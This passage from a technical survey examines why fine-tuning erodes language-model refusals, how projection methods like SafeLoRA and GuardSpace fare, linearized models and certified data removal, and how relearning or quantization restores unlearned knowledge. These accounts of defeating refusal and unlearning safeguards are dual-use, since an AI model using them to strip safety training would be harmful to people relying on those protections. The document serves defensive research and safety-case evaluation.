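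The law also applies only for a limited time. Unless the initial overlap is exactly zero, the lower bound on drift starts out negative, and the expansion may no longer be accurate by the time the t² term makes the bound positive. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common, though the researchers don't know why.

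The assumption of an ideal starting model matters too. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker version, but it still implies that no small change can improve refusals to first order. Real models can have much room to improve. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27% of unsafe prompts before fine-tuning and 8.5% after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K.

### What the experiments test

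Springer and colleagues' experiments test whether F is low-rank and whether a model's overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, predicts the damage. They compute the score from the actual weight change and a compressed version of F. The experiments don't measure how drift or damage grows with time.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on several datasets. A judge model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

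| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: full | LLaMA: LoRA | LLaMA: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 instructions chosen for their harmful effect | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
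| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Benign data clearly did harm in many of these runs, but not all. LLaMA's score didn't rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, although the paper describes degradation as unavoidable.

For full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It failed on the 100 chosen instructions, and it showed no clear relationship with harm for LoRA. Its partial success is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters at random. Because the score uses F from before fine-tuning, this success also suggests that the original sensitive directions remain informative.

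The evidence for low rank is weaker than it looks, because Springer and colleagues estimated F from only 100 safe answers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* more usefully compares 100 examples of refusals with 100 of science questions. The largest eigenvalue was 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions.

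The same paper reports that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. After 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science. A projection based on the original sensitivities could therefore miss directions that become important later. But part of this rise may be a result of the damage to refusal behaviour. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is small while the model gives the refusal a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

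Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how the parameters of Qwen3-8B moved during fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions. They defined danger directions by training copies of the model on harmful data, and a safety direction by training another copy on safety preferences. Movement along the danger directions was fast at first and then slowed, whereas the t² law predicts that it starts slowly and speeds up. This looks more like a run whose gradient overlapped with the danger directions from the beginning.

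The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, but then to below 1 as the drift slowed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model withstands moderate drift but fails once it leaves a safe region. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so a constraint on that direction alone would have prevented almost none of the drift.

Choosing data with a harmless initial gradient doesn't solve the problem either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* ranked ordinary instructions by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, then fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. The model's share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 54%, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on 100 random instructions.

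### Do projections work in practice?

Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 3.6% after fine-tuning on GSM8K with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% with AsFT, a rival method that penalizes updates in harmful directions. Accuracy was also slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 28% against 26%. Across three tasks, the average harmful score was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 8.1% with AsFT. These results don't isolate the effect of the projection, because GuardSpace also trains only the parts of each weight matrix that respond least to harmful prompts and freezes the rest.

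Independent tests of SafeLoRA have had more mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA, choosing the most accurate version of each model. The table shows their results for the two larger models on mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions.

| Model and task | Harmful before | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
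| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.1% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 5.1% | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 6.8% | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 6.8% | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made both models safer after training on mathematics but less safe after training on science. On two smaller models, it reduced harmful answers for both tasks.

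Some apparent safety gains may be gains in coherence. After training on multiple-choice questions, models often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, the harmful rate on this task was 48.7% with ordinary LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, but the first figure may overstate how dangerous ordinary LoRA made the model.

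Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has its own subspace. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along those directions. Compared with an equally large part along random directions, this part improved mathematics more, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful.

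Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the result. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The model seems to be sensitive to any kind of training along these directions, so blocking them limits learning in general. This is strong evidence against subspaces like SafeLoRA's, but less direct evidence against GuardSpace, which uses the inputs from harmful prompts. However, they also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations.

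LoRA can serve as a constraint set at the start because it restricts updates to low rank. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 ordinary instructions, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. With 5,000 instructions, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose only from 4.5% to 9.1%, so the protection lasts much longer in some models than in others.

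### Updating the constraint during training

The natural reply to Springer and colleagues is to recompute the protected directions during training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the reverse problem of protecting general abilities during safety training. Every few steps, their method computes the gradients of a helpfulness loss and a truthfulness loss, and removes these two directions from the safety gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers and varied how often they recomputed the directions.

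| Protected directions | SimpleQA (facts) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33% | 73.50% | 64.33% |
| None | 1.57% | 73.43% | 63.22% |
| Computed once | 1.50% | 74.93% | 60.81% |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91% | 72.93% | 61.92% |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35% | 72.79% | 63.40% |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49% | 72.36% | 59.89% |

On SimpleQA, computing the projection once worked no better than using none, while updating it frequently preserved the original score. We would expect this if the important directions move. But the fixed projection gave the best MMLU score, and updating every two steps gave the worst IFEval score, so updating more often doesn't protect every score. Sun and colleagues describe their guarantee as local and first-order, meaning that it covers the chosen losses for a small step, not general ability after a whole training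 run.

Yuan and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the starting model instead of protecting fixed directions. In principle, this limit applies however the model and its features change. But they measure the divergence on general inputs, so a developer who wants to protect refusals would need to measure it on harmful requests as well.

Another option is replay, which *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as adding examples of safe behaviour to the task data. Methods such as SafeAnchor combine replay with a projection. A few safety examples can also repair a model after fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 did the same after 5,000 instructions.

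## Can a model be fine-tuned so that the assumptions hold by construction?

A model can be fine-tuned so that the assumptions hold by construction if the developer restricts what fine-tuning can change. Training only a final linear layer, or training the linearized model, is a convex problem with the usual supervised fine-tuning losses. Keeping training data in separate shards or adapters allows exact removal of that data without convexity. The linear designs lose little accuracy on tasks close to pretraining, but they can lose a lot on tasks that need new features.

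### A linear head on a frozen network

A linear head is a single layer that turns a network's internal features into outputs. If the developer freezes the rest of the network, those features stay fixed and training the head is a convex problem. A penalty on the head's weights makes the problem strongly convex, so the Newton-step certificate of Guo and colleagues applies. The developer can calculate the constants in this certificate, unlike those in the certificates for deep networks. On handwritten digits, a bound calculated from the actual data was several orders of magnitude tighter than the worst-case formula, so far more training examples could be removed before the model needed retraining.

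The scene classifier described earlier and the film-review classifier from the same paper both use this design. For the film-review classifier, each removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for retraining. If the head is trained with squared error instead of logistic regression, the curvature is constant, so a Newton step gives exactly the head that retraining would produce. Removal then has ε = 0 and needs no noise.

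The certificate does not cover data that shaped the frozen part. Suppose the frozen part multiplies its input by a, the head multiplies the result by b, and a private record changed a from 1 to 2 during pretraining. If the target output equals the input in the remaining data, the correct head for these features is b = 0.5. A removal method can find this value exactly, but a is still 2, and anyone who inspects it can see the record's effect.

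Guo and colleagues extend the guarantee to the frozen part by training it with differential privacy. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the two parts. Their classifier of house numbers, which supported ten removals at a total ε of about 0.1, reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole network privately. This method doesn't help with an existing language model pretrained without differential privacy.

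A language model also ends in a linear layer, which turns features into a score for each possible token. Training only this layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem, unless the model also uses the layer's weights to encode its input, as some models do. But with 4,096 features and 150,000 tokens, the layer has about 600 million weights, far too many for an ordinary Newton step. Squared error would make the step feasible, because all the outputs would share one 4,096-by-4,096 curvature matrix, but developers normally train language models with cross-entropy.

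LoRA doesn't have the same advantage, even though it also freezes the pretrained weights. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if everything else is frozen, the loss depends on an update T to one layer only through TH, where H contains that layer's inputs. TH is linear in T, but the layers above are nonlinear, which can make the loss non-convex in T. Training T as a product of two matrices adds to the non-convexity. The paper's theorems don't rule out local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum.

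### Training the linearized model

A more flexible design linearizes the whole network around θ₀ before fine-tuning. The developer then trains and deploys the linearized model, so there is no linearization error to measure. Training adjusts w, the change in the weights from θ₀.

With a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², every set of training data again has exactly one best w. With squared error, a single Newton step on the remaining data then gives exactly the retrained weights, whether we remove one example or half the dataset. The output gradients also stay fixed, so a suitable constraint chosen at the start remains valid, as the previous section explained.

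Early linearized networks were much less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, closed much of the gap with three changes:

- **Squared error instead of cross-entropy.** A linearized model's outputs can grow very large, which makes training with cross-entropy unstable.
- **Leaky ReLU activations.** An ordinary ReLU unit has zero gradient when its input is negative. In a linearized model that gradient never changes, so some weights would hardly train at all.
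- **Steps adjusted for curvature.** In an ordinary network they examined, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature fell from about 1,480 to 180 during training, which made the problem easier. A linearized model's curvature is constant, so the optimizer has to correct for it.

Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, later linearized a vision transformer, ViT-L/16. The table compares the accuracy of both linearized models with that of ordinary fine-tuning and a linear head, listing tasks in order of their distance from ImageNet, the image dataset used to pre-train both networks. For ViT-L/16, fine-tuning changed only the last seven attention blocks.

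| Task | ResNet-50: ordinary | ResNet-50: linearized | ResNet-50: head | ViT-L/16: ordinary | ViT-L/16: linearized | ViT-L/16: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 93.3% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Dogs | 86.2% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 84.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Birds | 80.4% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Aircraft | 85.5% | 65.5% | 45.8% | 77.7% | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| Cars | 90.4% | 72.9% | 52.7% | 75.6% | 71.3% | 57.4% |

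Over seven tasks, the linearized transformer averaged 84.5% and the ordinary one 85.5%, but the linearized one scored 17 points lower on the aircraft task.

Linearized models are also easier to train privately. With ε = 1, training the last attention block on the bird task gave 46.3% accuracy for the linearized model and 11.0% for the ordinary one, though a linear head did nearly as well as the linearized model, at 44.9%.

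### Removing a user's data

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, built a data-removal method on this design. They train the core weights θ₀ as usual on data that nobody will ask to delete, then train the linear weights w on user data. Setting w to zero removes all the user data exactly, because θ₀ never depended on it.

Removing only some of the data is less exact in practice. The removal step requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has too many entries to store for a network with millions of weights. Golatkar and colleagues therefore approximate the step by gradient descent and add noise to hide the remaining error. They prove an upper limit on how much information about the deleted data remains in the weights. The proof depends on strong convexity, which the penalty guarantees. A stronger penalty improves removal but lowers accuracy.

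Ten deletion requests together removed 10% of the training images. Each request took two or three passes through the data, instead of the 50 needed for retraining. The resulting model closely matched a retrained one on several tests, including how quickly it relearned the deleted images.

Because the developer chose μ, an auditor can also use the remaining gradient to bound how far such a model's weights are from the retrained weights, as in the first section.

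### Adding and removing skills

A linearized model is linear in w, so if w₁ and w₂ come from separate training runs, using w₁ + w₂ changes every output by exactly the sum of the changes each would make alone. Subtracting w₁ later undoes its effect completely.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, then added all eight weight changes to the pretrained model. In a separate test, they subtracted one task's weight change from the pretrained model to make it forget that task while keeping at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet.

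| Model | Accuracy after adding eight tasks: ordinary | Linearized | Accuracy on a task after subtracting it: ordinary | Linearized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1% | 88.5% | 18.0% | 7.9% |

The linearized models were better at both, though somewhat worse at single tasks. The advantage came from linearizing them before fine-tuning. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues linearized the ordinary models only after fine-tuning, the sum of eight tasks reached just 57.1% on ViT-B/32. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't keep these models close to their linear approximation.

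Linearity doesn't guarantee that a change for one task leaves the model's outputs on other tasks' inputs unchanged. That is a separate property, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. They find that pretraining produces it and that linearization strengthens it. Subtracting a task's change from the pretrained model suppresses a skill but doesn't remove any data, so the model may still contain whatever pretraining taught it about the task.

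### Linearized language models

Interest in these methods has continued. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis, repeats the finding that linearized models are better at task arithmetic and describes more efficient linearized models as a goal for the field. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) includes tests on T5-base, a small language model.

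*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) trained a linearized version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on human preferences about helpfulness and verbosity. Training took about 3.5 hours per preference, versus 2.5 for the ordinary model. Combining the two weight changes in different proportions gave smoother trade-offs in the linearized model than in the ordinary one, and generally more helpful answers at similar verbosity. This shows that the method can run on a modern language model, but the experiment is small and doesn't test refusals or data removal.

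It also lacks the convex guarantees. Erdogan used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. If only the rejected answer's score changes, the DPO loss levels off at a finite value whether that score rises or falls. A convex function can't do this unless it is constant. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because expected reward always stays between the lowest and highest rewards. Linearizing a language model therefore makes supervised fine-tuning convex, but not DPO or reinforcement learning.

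It also matters which model is deployed. Erdogan describes the final model as the pretrained weights plus a weighted sum of the learned changes. If a developer uses those weights in the original network instead of the linearized one, the linearization error returns, and its size is again uncertain.

### A penalty on distance

A developer who wants to keep the ordinary network can penalize the distance from its pretrained weights. The penalty limits how far the weights can move and usually reduces the linearization error. But the deployed model is still nonlinear, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that its training objective is still non-convex.

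A strong enough penalty can make a non-convex loss convex. The loss (t² − 1)² has two minima, and its second derivative is never below −4. Adding the penalty (5/2)(t − t₀)² raises the second derivative by 5, so the total is at least 1 everywhere and there is only one minimum. However, the penalty worsens the fit. Starting from t₀ = 2, training ends with an output t² of about 1.68 instead of the target of 1.

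For a deep network, the penalty would have to outweigh the most negative curvature at any point training might reach, with or without the data. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the required strength for a large model, and a penalty that strong might prevent the model from learning the task.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose a version that switches the penalty off whenever moving away from the pretrained weights would lower the task loss. This helps the model learn, but training no longer minimizes one fixed loss, so a removal proof that compares the minima of two losses would not apply.

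### Separate shards and adapters

Exact removal needs no assumption about the loss if the developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. SISA, a method by Bourtoule and others, does this and combines the models' outputs. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. The result has the same distribution as repeating the whole procedure without the record, so it meets the definition of exact unlearning (ε = δ = 0) in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. This works for any network and any training method, including reinforcement learning.

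Adapters make this practical for large models because the shards can share one frozen network. *BLADE* (2026) notes that disabling LoRA adapters leaves the original model intact. Dropping an adapter removes everything it learned, including what it learned from examples that nobody asked to delete. Retraining the adapter without the deleted examples keeps what it learned from the others.

The guarantee depends on keeping the parts independent. If the developer trains a second adapter while the first is active, the second can learn from the first one's outputs, so removing the first no longer completely removes the influence of its training data. The same problem arises if the developer uses data that is later deleted to decide how to combine the adapters.

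Running a separate model for every shard takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues linearize the models so that a single model with the averaged weights gives exactly the same outputs as averaging the outputs of all the shards. They fine-tuned only the last attention block. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 85.0% with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, 81.3% with ten linearized shards and 75.7% with 50. Averaging the weights of 50 ordinary fine-tuned models gave only 62.2%. Removal is exact whether the averaged models are linearized or ordinary, so linearity helps here only by making the combined model more accurate.

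Dropping 25 shards from the 50-shard model lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Retraining one shard was about 50 times faster than retraining on all the data.

This saving shrinks quickly when deletion requests are scattered. Fifty random deletions from 50 equal shards affect about 32 shards on average, so handling the deletions together takes almost two-thirds of the work of full retraining. A developer could put all the material on one dangerous subject in a single shard from the start, but would have to know in advance that it might need to be removed.

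Sharding also tends to hurt performance on rare classes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which could be a problem for safety training. If a model learns to refuse an unusual kind of request from 500 examples, each of 50 shards would contain only about ten of them.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What the proof gives | Data it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen network | Certified removal, or exact removal with squared error | Data that trained only the head | Up to 40 points of accuracy in the table of image tasks |
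| Linearized model | A unique minimum for each dataset, and an exact formula for removal with squared error | Fine-tuning data | Up to 20 points of accuracy, and up to twice the computation per answer |
| Distance penalty | A limit on the linearization error, if the developer can establish the smoothness constants | Outputs on the fine-tuning inputs | Lower accuracy when the penalty is strong |
| Separate shards or adapters | Exact removal for any loss | Data that trained only one shard or adapter | About 4 points of accuracy with ten linearized shards and 9 with 50, and worse results on rare classes |

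A linearized model needs extra computation because it must calculate ∇f(x; θ₀)·w alongside the ordinary output. Liu and colleagues found that linearizing only the last attention block was often accurate enough and added little computation.

### Tasks that need new features

The most serious objection to the linear designs is that they fail where fine-tuning is most useful, on tasks that require new features. A linear head can only recombine the pretrained network's final features, and a linearized model can only recombine the gradients of that network's output with respect to its parameters. If two inputs have the same gradients at θ₀, training the linearized model changes its output by the same amount on both, regardless of the training data, whereas an ordinary network can learn new features that distinguish them.

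The image results fit this explanation. The linearized models did well at classifying pets and dogs, which ImageNet covers extensively, and poorly at classifying types of aircraft and cars. Achille and colleagues conclude that we can expect the method to work only when the new task is close enough to the pretraining task.

A better starting point can recover some of the accuracy lost by linearizing. Achille and colleagues changed how ResNet-50 summarizes its final features, which raised the linearized model's accuracy on cars from 72.9% to 83.7%, compared with 90.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Golatkar and colleagues included 30% of the aircraft images in the core data, which made the model more accurate and removal easier. But the removal guarantee doesn't cover task data used this way, because that data shapes the frozen weights.

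Larger pretrained models may need fewer new features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report accuracy both directly and as a share of single-task accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of single-task accuracy, which was about 4 percentage points lower with linearized fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest CLIP model, but only about 1 point lower for the largest. The comparison covers three models, all image classifiers.

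The linearized model also does well on small datasets. Achille and colleagues found that it usually beat ordinary fine-tuning when there were only a few images per class, except on aircraft. This is encouraging for safety fine-tuning that uses a few hundred examples to adjust behaviour the model has already learned, but much less so for the long supervised training that turns a base model into a reasoning model, because that training substantially changed the features in the models Nguyen and colleagues measured.

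## What must be checked before a proof supports a safety claim about a particular model?

A developer must check that the proof's conclusion is strong enough to support the safety claim. The proof's assumptions must also hold for every model the proof compares, on the prompts that matter, and for the version people use. Most of these checks are experiments, because a theorem can't establish its own assumptions.

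### What each guarantee proves

| Safety claim | What the guarantee proves if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| This data caused that behaviour | The rate at which a chosen measurement changes as training begins to give the data less weight |
| This data no longer affects the model | Removal and retraining produce any given kind of model with similar probabilities, within the limits set by ε and δ |
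| This edit changed nothing else | One layer's output stays the same on a sample of its inputs |
| This fine-tuning left the refusals alone | The weights don't move along directions that were sensitive at the start, or a layer's output stays the same on recorded prompts |

Each claim goes further than the proof beside it. For example, a proof about a rate of change does not establish the effect of leaving the data out entirely.

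Tests can also fail to measure what a guarantee promises. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that papers sometimes say they aim to remove the influence of data but measure only whether the model stops giving certain answers. A model that refuses every question on the subject would pass, even if a model retrained without the data would have answered some of them.

### The retrained model must meet the assumptions too

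Attribution and removal guarantees compare the deployed model with a retrained model that nobody has built. The assumptions must hold for both, but the developer can directly test only the deployed one.

Let a model's refusal score on a prompt be the log-odds that it refuses instead of complying. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of refusal, and a score of 2 means 88%. Suppose the deployed model scores 2.0, and a linearized model predicts a score of 1.8 after retraining without certain data. If this prediction could be off by 0.3, the retrained model might score anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1, so the developer can't tell whether the data made refusal more or less likely. The linearization error might be only 0.01 for the deployed model but much larger for the retrained one, because training without the data could take a different path.

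Certificates that use curvature have the same problem, because their constants must hold throughout a region that contains both models. The noise-based certificate of Koloskova and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers any two starting models.

Training is random, so a single retrained model isn't a complete benchmark for data removal. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), Yong, Ong and Chan compared models after data removal with a population of retrained models. They found that output tests can overestimate how well a method removed the data, because the models' internal representations still differ systematically from those of retrained models.

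### Average error and rare prompts

Suppose a linearized model predicts a refusal score of 2, and compliance becomes more likely than refusal when the score falls below 0. If the prediction is off by at most 0.3, the real score is at least 1.7, which means at least an 85% chance of refusal. If it is off by 3, the real score could be −1, which means a 27% chance of refusal, so the model would be more likely to comply.

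A small average error doesn't give the same protection. If the error averages 0.3 over a set of prompts, 15% of them could have an error of 2 and the rest no error. The average also applies only to prompts like those in the test set, and an attacker looking for a prompt that works won't choose from that set. The published linearization errors are mostly averages on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and film reviews.

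A bound on average error can be enough when no small number of mistakes could do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses one for such a setting, where an AI research agent works in an isolated data centre that the developer regularly resets. That condition does not hold for a model that answers the public's questions about weapons, because one bad answer could do serious harm.

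Certified removal gives better protection against rare prompts than an average does. Its definition applies to any test of the model, including an automated search for a prompt that reveals deleted data. So ε and δ limit how much more often such a search can succeed against the model than against retrained models.

Even so, one particular model can differ from one particular retrained model. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found slightly altered versions of over 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images that a model still recognized after removal but a retrained model did not. These experiments are a better reason for concern than the paper's theorem that some disagreement is inevitable. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it guarantees disagreement with a probability of only about 3 in 100,000.

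### Removing data is not removing an ability

A model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows they have the same parents. The researchers chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that each model knew, then removed only these facts or some of their supporting facts too. The table shows the results for Gemma4-31B with one of the five removal methods. The first score is 0 if the chains of supporting facts are intact and 1 if every chain is broken.

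| Facts removed | Chains broken | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| The 100 facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Those and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Those and a smaller set that cuts every chain found | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Breaking nearly all the chains also destroyed most of the model's knowledge of related characters. Wang and colleagues had chosen unusually hard cases, the facts with the most supporting chains. Their score also measures whether the model retains the supporting facts, not whether it combines them to recover the deleted one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this recovery more directly, with questions that require indirect reasoning. It compared six removal methods on three models and found that a method could seem effective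 on one kind of reasoning question and much less effective on another.

A model retrained without the data could make the same inferences, so successful data removal may leave the ability intact. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) reports this in knowledge-graph embeddings, models that score how plausible a link between two entities is. A model retrained without certain facts still recovered some of them from the rest of the graph. Yoon and colleagues argue that such answers are consistent with correct removal. If the developer wants the model not to answer at all, that is a policy decision, and closeness to a retrained model is the wrong standard for it.

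A claim that a model can't help with something dangerous therefore needs tests of that ability, even if the model has a certificate. Leaving the relevant material out of pretraining is often more effective than removing it later, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error.

### Later versions of the model

Further training can bring back what a removal method seemed to have erased, even if the new data is harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this in language models. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks on its model to about 40%, and recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune again.

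The kernel view partly explains how harmless text can strengthen forgotten knowledge. This can happen if the two have similar output gradients, and therefore a large NTK entry. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits this explanation to knowledge that came from fine-tuning, because the kernel description doesn't capture pretraining.

Compressing a model can restore knowledge that was removed from it, even without further training. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.31 and an edited weight of 0.33 both become 0.3, and the edit disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two weights remain different. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that 4-bit compression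 tended to restore forgotten knowledge while 8-bit compression changed little, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found a similar difference in Llama-2-7B. However, the effects of the method in *KUDA* (2026) largely survived both.

These failures involve methods without certificates. A valid removal certificate partly carries over to later versions, because two statistically similar models stay similar when both go through the same compression or further training. But the certificate then compares the model with a retrained model changed in the same way, which may have learned the dangerous material too. The certificate also no longer holds if the new training data includes the deleted examples, or text the original model wrote after learning from them.

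Other evidence doesn't carry over in this way. A linearization error describes one set of fine-tuned weights, and a preservation equation describes one edit. Zhang and colleagues partly cover later versions by bounding how much knowledge a model could regain if its weights moved by a limited distance. They show that the bound extends to models from certified removal, but a developer would still need to know how far later training will move the weights.

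Missing knowledge is harder to restore to a model that never saw the relevant data than to one that had the knowledge removed later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps of deliberate retraining to regain the knowledge, while a model with later removal needed no more than 50. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model gave robust protection in tests of up to 10,000 retraining steps.

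### A checking procedure

Before relying on a guarantee that uses a linear or convex approximation, a developer can take these steps:

1. Write down the claim, the measurement and the largest acceptable error before seeing any results. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.
2. Collect prompts that matter for the claim, including rare and adversarial ones. Measure the linearization error on each, and compare it with that prompt's margin.
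3. Retrain without several other sets of data that resemble the one in question in size and subject, using more than one random seed.
4. Compare the predicted effect of each removal with the actual effect. Both must refer to the same measurement and the same kind of retraining, and the prediction should get the sign and size right as well as the ranking.
5. Repeat the relevant tests after any further training, editing or compression.

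Step 3 uses other data because a developer who has retrained without the data in question can deploy that model. The procedure is therefore most useful when the developer expects many similar requests or wants to trace many behaviours.

If the data was used in pretraining, even one full retraining run may be too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or the best checkpoint from before the model saw the data. They ask developers to state what the substitute fails to capture. For example, a small model may not have learned the ability, so it can't show whether removing it would work in a large model.

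### How many trials?

Suppose a trial fails if the predicted and actual effects of a removal on the refusal rate differ by more than a tolerance of one percentage point. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no trials fail, setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, roughly 3/n when n is large.

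| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent, and they must vary whatever the claim is about. Giving 300 prompts to one retrained model tests many prompts but only one retraining run. Ten paraphrases of each of 30 prompts are closer to 30 trials than to 300. The measurements must also be precise enough for the tolerance. If a model refuses 90% of 500 prompts, the standard error of that figure is about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to check a tolerance of one percentage point.

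A 1% bound on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Testing alone can rarely rule out such rare failures, which is a good reason to want a proof. But a proof's conclusion is only as secure as the evidence for its assumptions. If experiments show only that the linearization error is small in 99% of cases, the proof may not hold in the remaining 1%.

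### The role of a proof in a safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

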